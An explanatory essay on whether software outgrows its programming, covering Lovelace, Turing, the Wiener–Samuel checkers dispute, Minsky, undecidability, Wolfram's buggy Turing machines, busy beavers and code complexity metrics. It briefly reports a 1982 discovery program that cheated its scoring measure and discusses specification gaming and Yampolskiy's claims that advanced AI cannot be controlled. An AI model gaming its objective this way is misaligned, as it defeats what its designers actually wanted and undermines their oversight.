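# Does complex software find ways around its own programming, and does code complexity predict unexpected behaviour?

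## What does the claim mean, and where did it come from?

Software sometimes does things its designers did not want. Many people believe this becomes more likely as programs grow more complex, and some say a complex enough program will eventually find a way around its own programming. The fear behind this stronger claim is older than computers. Burck (1964) linked it to the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster in a *Fortune* magazine feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*

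The everyday claim bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

- Complex code has more defects than simple code.
- Large systems produce interactions between their parts that nobody foresaw, even where each part works.
- Software works around its instructions. It satisfies the letter of what people told it to do and misses what they meant.

"Complexity" means different things in different claims. In claims about defects, it means the size and structure of the code, such as how many lines and branches it has. In claims about interactions, it means the number of parts that affect one another. In the claim about workarounds, it means the strength of a search, or how many possible actions or strategies a program tries to get a high score. A program can have one kind of complexity without the others. For example, a learning program a few pages long can try more strategies than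 its author could read in a lifetime, while a payroll system with millions of lines may do no searching.

### Four terms and a square root

A specification is a formal or informal statement, separate from the program itself, of what the program should do. A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is a mistake in the code that can make the program depart from its specification. A failure is a departure from the specification observed while the program runs. Unintended behaviour is the broadest of the four terms and covers anything a program does that its designers did not want, whatever the cause.

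An eight-line program shows how these differ. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) gave a routine for finding the square root of a number X, which he credited to Newton. The program starts with the guess R = 1 and replaces R with the average of R and X/R. It then calculates the error, V = X − R². If V is more than 0.001 away from zero, the program repeats these steps with the new R; otherwise it stops and prints the answer. For X = 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and the loop ends at the last of these.

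But the last line of the program, at least in the online copy of the essay, prints V where it should print R. (The mistake may be the transcriber's and not Minsky's.) So a user who wants the square root of 2 gets about −0.000006 instead of 1.414, even though the machine carried out every line exactly as written. The requirement to print an approximate square root is the specification, the wrong letter is a defect, and the wrong output is a failure.

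The routine still has problems after the letter is corrected. Given X = −1, it sets R to zero on its first pass and fails on its second by dividing by zero. This is another defect if the specification covers negative numbers, although it will never cause a failure for someone who enters only positive numbers. Given X = 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01, the routine stops at about 0.0323, more than three times the correct value, because the square of 0.0323 is within 0.001 of X. Whether this is a defect depends on the specification. If the specification requires only a number whose square is within 0.001 of X, the code has no defect, but its useless answer is still unintended behaviour.

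### Lovelace's note and Turing's surprises

Arguments about whether a program can do anything that nobody programmed it to do usually start with the notes Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

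Later writers turned this into the stricter rule that a computer can do only what its programmers tell it. Lovelace did not write "only", and her other notes fit the rule badly. In Note F she stressed that the engine, which had not been built, could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, provided the series of operations was known. She even suggested that people might invent arbitrary laws for a series and have the engine compute numbers they would not otherwise have thought of. Note D comes close to the modern claim about interactions. She wrote that several sets of effects often go on in the engine at once, partly independent and partly influencing each other, and that even tracing them correctly is hard, as it is in other problems with very many entangled conditions.

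A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing could draw on experience with real machines. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and pointed out the missing "only" in a footnote. In reply to the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, he wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he calculated in a hurry, assumed that one voltage ought to equal another, forgot that he had assumed it, and was then astonished by the result. Someone can write every line of a program without knowing everything it will do, because knowing a fact does not mean immediately knowing all its consequences. Turing thought the objection rested on the opposite assumption, a fallacy to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone.

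Turing also distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine works as designed but types out something false, such as "0 = 1". An abstract machine is a mathematical object with no physical parts to fail, so it cannot make errors of functioning, and in that sense machines never make mistakes. It can still make errors of conclusion. Minsky's square-root routine makes an error of this second kind when it prints V for R.

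His other remarks were about how far anyone can predict a machine. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He acknowledged that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. Comparing the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, he answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes only more limited, temporary ones.

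### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

The dispute became a direct quarrel in 1960. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* had launched the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a family of checkers-playing machines at IBM.

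Wiener explained that the simplest game-playing machines give fixed weights to a few factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and play whichever legal move scores highest. Opponents find them rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have best distinguished won games from lost ones, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machines clearly outplayed the person who had programmed them. He wrote that they thus "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

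The checkers evidence supports less than that phrase suggests. The machine's author could not foresee its moves, but he wanted it to win and it did. Wiener noted that the machine could weigh only a rigid list of factors and that it was clumsy in the endgame. His examples of behaviour that nobody would want were hypothetical. One was a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Another was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

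Speed made this worse, because a machine may finish its task well before people understand it, even if, as Wiener allowed, they can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. Anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt therefore needs to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches their actual purpose. Researchers now study the gap between those two purposes under the name "specification gaming".

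Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to his own checkers program, denied that it had escaped anyone's control. His reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September of the same year, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves extracts. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in", he said, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified.

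Samuel's position did not soften much. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Two decades after the quarrel, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. Yet in the same drafts he endorsed a milder remark that Wiener had made in the early 1950s, that the dangers of the machine are those of human stupidities and shortcomings in material form. This concedes a good deal, because programmers do not intend to build their shortcomings into a program.

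Both men can be right, because "put in" has two senses. If it means that every output follows from the code and the data the machine receives, then Samuel's rule holds for all software, including software that learns, hardware faults aside. But if it means that somebody intended the output, or at least foresaw it, an eight-line square-root routine refutes him. Samuel mixes the two senses when he says that the machine's subsidiary intentions follow by rule from the programmer's, since a person can find a conclusion unwelcome even if it may well follow from their own intentions.

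No program literally finds a way around its programming, because it has only its code to act on. A later essay in The American Scholar restates, almost word for word, Lovelace's line that the computer does whatever we know how to order it to do. That is as true now as it was in 1843, but it leaves open whether the code people write matches what they want.

### Minsky and Rosenberg on programs that nobody understands

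Minsky, also at MIT, called the belief that computers do exactly what their programmers tell them "perfectly true in one sense" and "absolutely false in another". He wrote the 1967 essay to make the optimistic point that people can program ideas they have not fully worked out. In doing so, he also described how programmers lose track of their own programs, in more detail than Wiener had.

Minsky wrote that beginners write sequences of instructions, while experienced programmers write something more like a society of small procedures that call on one another for help. He gave the example of Bertram Raphael's question-answering program, which had to determine whether "has" in a sentence such as "Dick has a chain" means that Dick owns a chain or that a chain is one of his parts. A sub-program searched the stored facts. If they listed chains only as things people own, it chose ownership, and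 if they listed chains only as parts, it chose the other meaning. If they listed both, it made a finer comparison, and if that failed, it prompted the user to rephrase. The program could therefore interpret the same sentence differently depending on which facts the user had typed in earlier. Minsky likened the sub-program to a court that hears evidence. He argued that in a large program with many such courts, the person who wrote all of the rules has only a sketchy idea of when each rule will come into play.

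The next example was a repair to a program Warren Teitelman was developing to solve the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. In early runs the missionaries got eaten, so Teitelman typed in a piece of advice that made the part of the program that measured progress reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on one of them. He could do this without knowing much about how that part worked or where it sat in the program. This was convenient but risky, because some other patch might cause the program to skip the progress check in certain situations, and a missionary might get eaten after all. Whoever noticed would then have to either understand the program thoroughly or add yet another piece of advice.

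It is easy to make a mistake even when describing a patch. Minsky's own summary in English says that the advice rejects moves which leave unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on either side of the river, but omits the condition that this applies only when there are missionaries on both sides. A program that followed his summary exactly would never get everyone across, because the only legal first move would be to take over one missionary and one cannibal, and the only legal second move would be to row them both back.

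Minsky concluded that as a program grows through "partially-understood patches and fixes", the programmer loses the ability to predict what it will do and "begins to hope instead of know". He thought this was already true of some big programs and would soon get much worse, because time-sharing computers let several people work on one program from separate consoles, each testing it on different examples and inserting advice independently. He therefore rejected the saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to do, since "there isn't any one programmer". The program might become more effective without anyone understanding all of it, or it might get worse without anyone being able to fix it.

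Minsky gave no counts or measurements, but he attributed unexpected behaviour to how a program was developed rather than to its size as such. On his account, two programs of equal length could differ completely if one person had designed the first as a whole and a dozen people had patched the second over ten years.

Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), quoted Minsky's passage and described the working conditions that produce such programs. The designers of a large system seldom maintain it, because they move on to other projects once it runs. Deadlines and budgets reward getting a system to work now, not documentation or careful testing. After enough years of this, nobody can change the system without risking unpredictable consequences. Rosenberg relied mostly on testimony. Most of the computer scientists who discussed the subject could name a favourite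 incomprehensible system, often a large operating system. Their testimony is good evidence that experts found some systems baffling, but it doesn't show how often those systems failed.

In the same thesis, Rosenberg also argued against the simple version of the claim, holding that a complex system can still be understandable. MACSYMA, an enormous program for solving problems in integral calculus, and DENDRAL, a large one for interpreting mass spectrometry data, stayed understandable because each rested on a well-established theory outside the program. A user who suspected a mistake in MACSYMA could check it against calculus. How well people understand a system also depends on who they are and what they need from it. A booking system can be clear to the airline clerk who uses it every day but opaque to the analyst who has to modify it.

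Rosenberg defined a bug as any unwanted and unintended property of a program, which covers more than coding mistakes. In his account of a system that Bank of America built in the late 1960s, the problem began before the code was written. The designers discovered that no organised set of rules governed the whole business of banking. Staff had handled unusual transactions informally, case by case. To computerise the work, the bank had to write down rules where none had existed, and these discouraged the personal judgement that staff had used before. Nobody had intended to change how the bank made decisions. Programmers can thus implement a specification faithfully and still lose something that it left out.

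### The modern strong form

The boldest recent version of the claim comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the co-author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker) generalises from a timeline of failures: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." It predicts that such failures will become more frequent and severe in proportion to the systems' capability.

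The timeline has sixteen entries from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years, and the paper describes the trend as exponential. The timeline is weak evidence for a law. It records only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and does not include the number of AI systems in use each year. Many more were running in 2016 than in 1982, so the count of failures would probably rise even if each system had become more reliable. The entries also include very different kinds of failure. A 1982 program for making discoveries found out how to cheat instead, which is a real workaround. But the General Problem Solver of 1959 is listed only because it was too weak to solve real-world problems, and a champion-level Go program is listed because it lost one game.

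The word "eventually" is also a problem because it sets no deadline, so no record of success, however long, could count against the generalisation. A small enough program can still refute it, and Yampolskiy later gave an example. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that the makers of a fixed tic-tac-toe program can verify it at the level of the source code, and that it is in every sense controllable and safe. The remaining prediction, about proportion, could be tested, but the 2016 paper includes no measure of capability with which to test it.

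The 2020 paper also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who distinguishes technical failures from philosophical ones. In a technical failure, people misunderstand their own code, so the system does not work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build the wrong thing, which would help nobody even if it worked. Minsky's square-root routine has a small version of each problem. It prints the wrong variable, and even after that is fixed, it can produce a useless number that meets a stated tolerance.

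### What would count as evidence

Even very short programs can be impossible to predict, as undecidability results show formally, so a programmer's surprise proves little about complexity. To assess the three claims, we need evidence on whether trouble becomes more common as the relevant kind of complexity increases.

Testing the claim for defects requires many pieces of real code, with a measure of complexity and a count of the defects later found in each. Longer code has more room for mistakes and also scores higher on most complexity measures, so a simple correlation between complexity and defects is not enough. The claim gains support only if complicated code has more defects than simple code of the same length. If a complexity measure adds nothing once the number of lines is known, the evidence shows only that more code contains more mistakes. Whether larger programs have more defects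 per thousand lines is a separate question. Defect counts include only the defects somebody found, and heavily used code gets more scrutiny.

Outage and accident reports are a natural place to look for unforeseen interactions. The most telling cases are system failures in which every component met its own specification. An outage caused by one ordinary mistake that a test of that component alone would have caught is evidence against the claim, however large the system. Showing that interactions cause a larger share of failures as systems gain parts requires comparing systems of different sizes, or one system over the years as it grows. A collection of striking disasters cannot show this.

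Showing that software finds workarounds requires cases in which a program scored well on the measure its designers gave it while doing something they clearly did not want. The evidence is stronger if the designers said what they wanted before they saw the result, because almost any odd behaviour can look like a clever evasion afterwards. To test whether workarounds are linked to complexity, experimenters would have to keep the task and the measure the same and vary the strength of the search. The link would be supported if workarounds became more common as the search got stronger. Evidence against it would include stronger systems exploiting the same loopholes less often, or long, intricate programs that do no searching producing workarounds just as readily.

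## Does a program have to be complex to surprise its designer?

A simple program can surprise its designer. Minsky's square-root routine was only eight lines long and still went wrong, and shorter programs can go wrong in ways that are much harder to spot. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the Mathematica software, collected examples with only a handful of rules each.

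Most of them are Turing machines, a simple model of computing that Alan Turing devised in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, here 0 or 1 (Wolfram calls the symbols colours). A head sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule fixes which symbol to write, whether to move the head one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. A machine with three states and two colours therefore needs at most six rules.

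### A machine that adds one until it reaches seven

Wolfram wrote a number in binary on a Turing machine's tape, started the head on the last digit, and stopped the machine once the head moved to the right of its starting point. One three-state machine added 1 to each whole number from 0 to 6, but turned 7 into 9.

To add one to a binary number, change the 1s at the end to 0s, moving left, until you reach a 0, and change that 0 to a 1. So 0111, which is 7, becomes 1000, which is 8. Wolfram's machine does the carrying correctly, but when a number ends in 111 its head makes some extra movements on the way back and writes wrong digits. A slightly simpler machine gives the same outputs with four rules:

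| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 0, move left, stay in A |
| B | leave it, move right, go to C | never happens |
| C | leave it, move right, go to A | never happens |

Starting from 0111, the machine stays in state A while it changes the three 1s to 0s, and then writes a 1 over the leading 0. The tape now holds 1000, which is the right answer, and the head only has to move back across the three 0s without changing them. The machine crosses the first 0 in state B and the second in state C, but then it returns to state A, where the rule for a 0 is to write a 1, because that is how a carry ends. It therefore changes the last digit to 1 and stops with 1001 on the tape, which is 9.

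When a number ends in one or two 1s, the head has fewer 0s to cross and runs off the end before the machine returns to state A. So the machine fails on exactly the numbers that end in 111, which are one in eight. A designer who tested it on 0 to 6 would have seen seven correct answers.

Removing state C fixes the machine. If it stays in B instead of going to C, it crosses any number of 0s harmlessly and always adds one. This two-state machine is number 453 in Wolfram's numbering.

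Wolfram's four-state machine number 118050142 is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72 instead of 64. It makes mistakes on much smaller numbers too, but corrects them before it stops. Whenever a carry leaves three 0s in a row for the machine to cross, the fourth state wrongly changes them to 1s, and the other rules change them back. In binary, 63 is six 1s, so the machine has to do this twice. The second time, it also spoils the three cells it has already corrected, and the next correction leaves an extra 1 in the eights place, which adds 8 to the result.

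Other machines failed more severely. One worked normally until it was given 42, then kept using more and more tape without ever stopping, and another entered an endless loop when given 151.

Wolfram found these machines, which nobody designed, by searching through every possible rule table, about four billion of them for four states, and picking out the ones that first fail late. More than nine million four-state machines add one correctly, while those that first fail at 63 are very rare. The examples prove that a tiny program can pass dozens of tests and still be wrong, but they don't prove that small programs usually do this. Late failures are also not always hard to find. The four-state machine fails on every number that ends in six or more 1s in binary, which is one number in 64, so a tester who tried large numbers at random would probably catch it within a few hundred attempts. However,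 Wolfram warns that there is no general limit to how rare a failure can be.

### What no checking program can do

No software tool can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem, and it means that no tool can reliably detect even one basic kind of misbehaviour, running forever, in every program.

For the proof, suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which takes the text of any program together with an input and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". We can use it to write a new program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out what that program would do if given its own text as input. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

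When Contrary receives its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The mathematician H. G. Rice extended this beyond stopping. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that no general method can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Computing n + 1 from an input n is such a property. Suppose a tool could tell, for every program, whether it does this. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P, throws away the result, and then outputs n + 1. The new program computes n + 1 exactly when P stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

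These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't rule out proving a particular program correct. Rice made the same point right after stating the result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Wolfram gave such a proof for machine 453. It uses mathematical induction to show that the machine turns a 0 followed by any number of 1s into a 1 followed by the same number of 0s, so a finite argument covers infinitely many inputs. No tool can recognise every program that adds one, but we can be certain that this program does. A checking tool can also avoid this limit by returning "don't know" when it can't decide, and it is useful if it doesn't do so too often.

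Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, which Harvey Mudd College's lecture notes call structural, as distinct from functional. Lines and branches can be counted from the text, so the theorem doesn't rule out computing complexity metrics.

The theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with only 500 cells of tape must eventually stop, run off the end or return to a situation it has already been in, and in the last case it will loop forever. In principle, we can always find out which by waiting. But 500 cells allow more than 10^150 arrangements of 0s and 1s, so this helps very little in practice.

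### Programs with no shortcut

Wolfram has a broader explanation for surprises, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step. A clock is reducible, because we can work out where its hand will be in a million minutes without watching it.

Computational irreducibility is different from undecidability. In *What Is Ruliology?*, Wolfram separated the two, explaining that a particular case may take an irreducible amount of work to settle, while there may be no general method for answering a question about what happens over infinite time. A program can be irreducible even if it is certain to stop.

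Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem have been proved. So has the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems take a long time to solve however cleverly anyone programs them. Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is everywhere is a conjecture. It rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's. His decades of experiments with simple rules make this plausible for the kinds of rules he studies, but they don't prove it or show how much of an ordinary payroll program is irreducible.

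Wolfram goes further and argues that if people could completely foresee what a program will do, they would have no reason to run it. He concludes that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything computationally significant. This conflates knowing that a program is correct with knowing what it will output. Someone can prove that a program multiplies correctly without knowing the product of two particular thousand-digit numbers, so they would still have a good reason to run it.

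One of Wolfram's own examples also shows this. It is a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule, and it turns a block of n cells into a block of 2n. The pattern looks random on the way, and the number of steps it takes to settle fluctuates unpredictably around 9n. Yet Wolfram could show that it always succeeds, because the border of the pattern never moves outwards and the activity inside never dies out, so the border keeps moving in until everything has settled. For another rule that looks much the same, he found no failure up to n = 100,000, but also no proof that it always succeeds. Wolfram calls the predictable features of an otherwise irreducible process "pockets of computational reducibility". Designers need the properties they care about to be predictable in this way, and they can often choose a design that makes this likely.

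### The Collatz loop and the busy beavers

No one has been able to settle what some very short programs do. The best known takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 5, it goes through 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the program reaches 1 from every starting number.

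The conjecture was still open in late November 2026, when Evans (2026) quoted the mathematician Paul Erdős in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* as saying, "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." But in September, Lech Mazur published a partial result on ProofAtlas, a site for AI-driven mathematics. He proved that a fixed positive share of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, with the number of steps at most about 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number.

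On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI help, that turned out to be a false alarm. The proof checker Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in Lean itself, as the developers explained in the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted.

The halting theorem does not rule out a proof of the Collatz conjecture, because it only rules out a general method that works for every program, and the Collatz loop is one particular program. Nobody has found a proof so far.

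The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, extends the question to every small machine. When all the two-symbol Turing machines with n states are started on a tape full of 0s, some stop and some run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. A program that could compute S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No program can solve that problem, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

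People can still find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine, which has nine rules, in 1989. A year later, Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner.

The proof also had to cover every other five-state machine. There are about 16.7 trillion rule tables, which the team reduced to 181,385,789 machines by discarding duplicates and rules that are never used. They wrote programs called deciders that each show whether machines of a certain kind stop or run forever. The deciders worked for all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it enters an infinite loop, so nobody could have found the loop by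 running the machine.

Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument, including the correctness of the deciders. This also counts against Wolfram's claim about significant programs, because the team could prove that the deciders give only correct answers before knowing what those answers would be.

The problem is much harder with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones. One of them, Antihydra, amounts to a puzzle much like Collatz. Start with 8. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2; if it is odd, triple it, subtract one and halve the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the list has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody has proved that this never happens, but Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of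 it at about 5 in 10^224,394,395, treating the sequence as if it were random.

There is a limit to what can be proved about some individual programs. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that stops only if the usual axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel nobody can prove this from those axioms alone, though stronger axioms could settle it. The researchers had to encode a question about the foundations of mathematics on purpose, and ordinary software, such as a booking system, would hardly ever contain one by accident.

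### From impossible in general to surprising in practice

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that advanced AI is unpredictable and cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as related impossibility results. He also offers a separate proof about AI smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict all of the AI's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is smarter.

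The proof does not rely on Rice's theorem or Wolfram's work. At most, it shows that nobody can predict every one of the program's decisions unaided. Somebody with a copy of the program, the same inputs and enough computing time could predict them by running it in advance, without becoming any smarter. Individual decisions can also be easy to guess, as when a much stronger chess program recaptures after losing its queen.

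Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and allows that people may do better than chance. He also notes that the makers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could not predict its moves but could predict that it would try to win. He quotes critics, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people might foresee the broad outcome from a system's values, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible physical processes are predictable if one ignores the small details.

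Safety often doesn't require predicting each action, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" doesn't follow. If a chess program passes every move through a short, correct check of the rules, it will never make an illegal move, even though nobody can tell which legal move it will choose. Such guarantees are harder to get for AI because few of the things people want from it are as easy to write down as the rules of chess, and large trained networks rarely have a structure that anyone knows how to reason about. These serious difficulties come from particular systems and goals, not from the halting problem.

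The paper also quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, two researchers on machine behaviour, who describe fundamental limits on verifying that code "will always satisfy desirable properties, unless we execute the code". Executing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient to verify this. A proof shows that machine 453 always adds one, so nobody has to run it on every number. Running the four-state machine on every number from 0 to 62 would give a false sense of security.

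An impossibility result about all programs tells us very little about how often programs surprise people. For any proposed checker, the halting proof constructs a program specifically to make it fail, which gives no reason to think that ordinary programs would do the same. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes an automatic tool for proving that programs stop. It could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines and was tried on device drivers, the software that lets an operating system control hardware. By contrast, mathematicians have not been able to determine whether Antihydra, a program with eleven rules, ever stops.

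A program can also surprise someone who could have predicted its behaviour. Anyone with a pencil can work out everything the four-rule adding machine will ever do, but it still surprises a person who tests it only up to 6.

### What length changes

In theory, program length does limit how hard a program can be to predict, and longer programs can be vastly harder. The longest finite run on a blank tape, S(n), grows from 107 steps with four states to 47,176,870 with five. With six states, the longest known run has too many steps to write out in ordinary digits. S(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

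But this applies to the most extreme program of each length, and a typical one may behave very differently. A million-line program with no loops, backward jumps or procedure calls executes each line at most once, so it must stop, and a reader could follow it from start to finish. The Collatz loop is only a few lines long, yet nobody knows whether it stops for every positive starting integer.

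## How is the complexity of code measured?

A complexity metric is a number computed from source code and meant to measure how complicated the code is. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) put the number of such metrics in the hundreds. Herraiz and Hassan wrote in *Beyond Lines of Code* that decades of research had produced no consensus on which ones best reflect complexity.

The simplest metric is lines of code. In *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues counted every line that was not blank or a comment, however many statements it held. The count therefore depends partly on layout, since a programmer can spread one statement over three lines or put three on one line.

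### Counting paths

In the 1970s, some companies limited the length of each part of a program to keep it manageable. IBM's limit was 50 lines. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines can hold 25 IF statements in a row. Each one can double the number of routes through the code, so there could be 2^25, or about 33.5 million, routes, and testers would probably only ever try a small fraction of them.

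The total number of routes makes a poor metric, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many. McCabe instead counted linearly independent paths, a set of basic routes from which one can build all the others. He called the result cyclomatic complexity:

M = E − N + 2P

The formula uses a flow graph of the code. N is the number of blocks of code, E is the number of arrows showing which block can follow which, and P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function.

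This ten-line function in the language Python averages a list of sensor readings. It skips negative readings, which here mean that the sensor failed.

```
def average(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r >= 0:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
    return total / count
```

Its flow graph has eight blocks:

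| Block | What happens there | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set total and count to 0 | 2 |
| 2 | is there another reading? | 3 if yes, 5 if no |
| 3 | is it zero or more? | 4 if yes, 2 if no |
| 4 | add it to the total and count it | 2 |
| 5 | is the count still 0? | 6 if yes, 7 if no |
| 6 | return nothing | 8 |
| 7 | return the average | 8 |
| 8 | end | – |

There are ten arrows, so M = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. McCabe also proved that you can get the same number by counting the decisions and adding one. The function has one loop and two ifs, which again gives 4. By the same rule, the program with 25 IFs scores 26.

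Four inputs are enough to follow four independent paths: an empty list, one negative reading, one valid reading, and two valid readings. The other paths can be derived from these by counting how often each path uses each arrow. For example, adding the counts for one negative reading to those for one valid reading, then subtracting those for the empty list, gives the counts for a list with one reading of each kind. Similar sums give the counts for a list of any length.

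Tools calculate even this metric in different ways. McCabe treated a condition such as "if A and B" as two decisions, because it is equivalent to one "if" statement nested inside another, but some tools count it as one decision. When Landman and colleagues left the operators for "and" and "or" out of the count, the scores of 1.3 million of their 17.6 million Java methods changed.

McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10 for each part of a program, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". A function might use a switch, a statement that picks one branch out of many, to print one of ten messages, nine for particular error codes and one for anything else. McCabe counted a ten-branch switch as nine decisions, so this function scores 10, although a reader can check each branch separately. The Collatz loop contains one loop and one if and scores only 3, but nobody knows whether it always stops.

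McCabe allowed large switches to exceed the limit. Watson and McCabe described a developer who tried to build this exemption into the metric by dividing a module's score by its number of switch branches. Anyone could then cut a module's score from 90 to 10 by adding a ten-way switch that did nothing.

*The 'Linearly Independent Paths' Metric for Java*, a University of Auckland guide, rejects the name "cyclomatic complexity", saying that the metric does not measure complexity, and names it after the paths it counts instead. The switch and the Collatz loop support this objection. The score is a good guide to how many tests a function needs but a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to work out.

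### Symbols, classes and changes

Maurice Halstead, a computer scientist at Purdue University, proposed a metric in the 1970s that ignores layout and branching. The metric, called volume, is V = N log₂ n, where N is the number of operators and operands in the code and n is the number of different ones. (This N is unrelated to the N in McCabe's formula.) The statement "total = total + r" contains five symbols, of which four are different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. This is the number of bits needed to write the statement if every symbol has a code of the same length.

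None of these metrics detects mistakes. If the programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=" in the averaging function, the function would wrongly skip readings of exactly zero, but its line count, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume would stay the same.

Other metrics describe classes, which in many languages bundle data together with the functions that work on it, called methods. Two of the best known come from Chidamber and Kemerer (1991), in *Towards a Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design*. Weighted methods per class, or WMC, adds up the complexities of a class's methods:

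WMC = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Chidamber and Kemerer did not specify how to measure the complexity of each method. With cyclomatic complexity, a class containing the averaging function and two methods without branches scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If every method counts as 1, the class scores 3.

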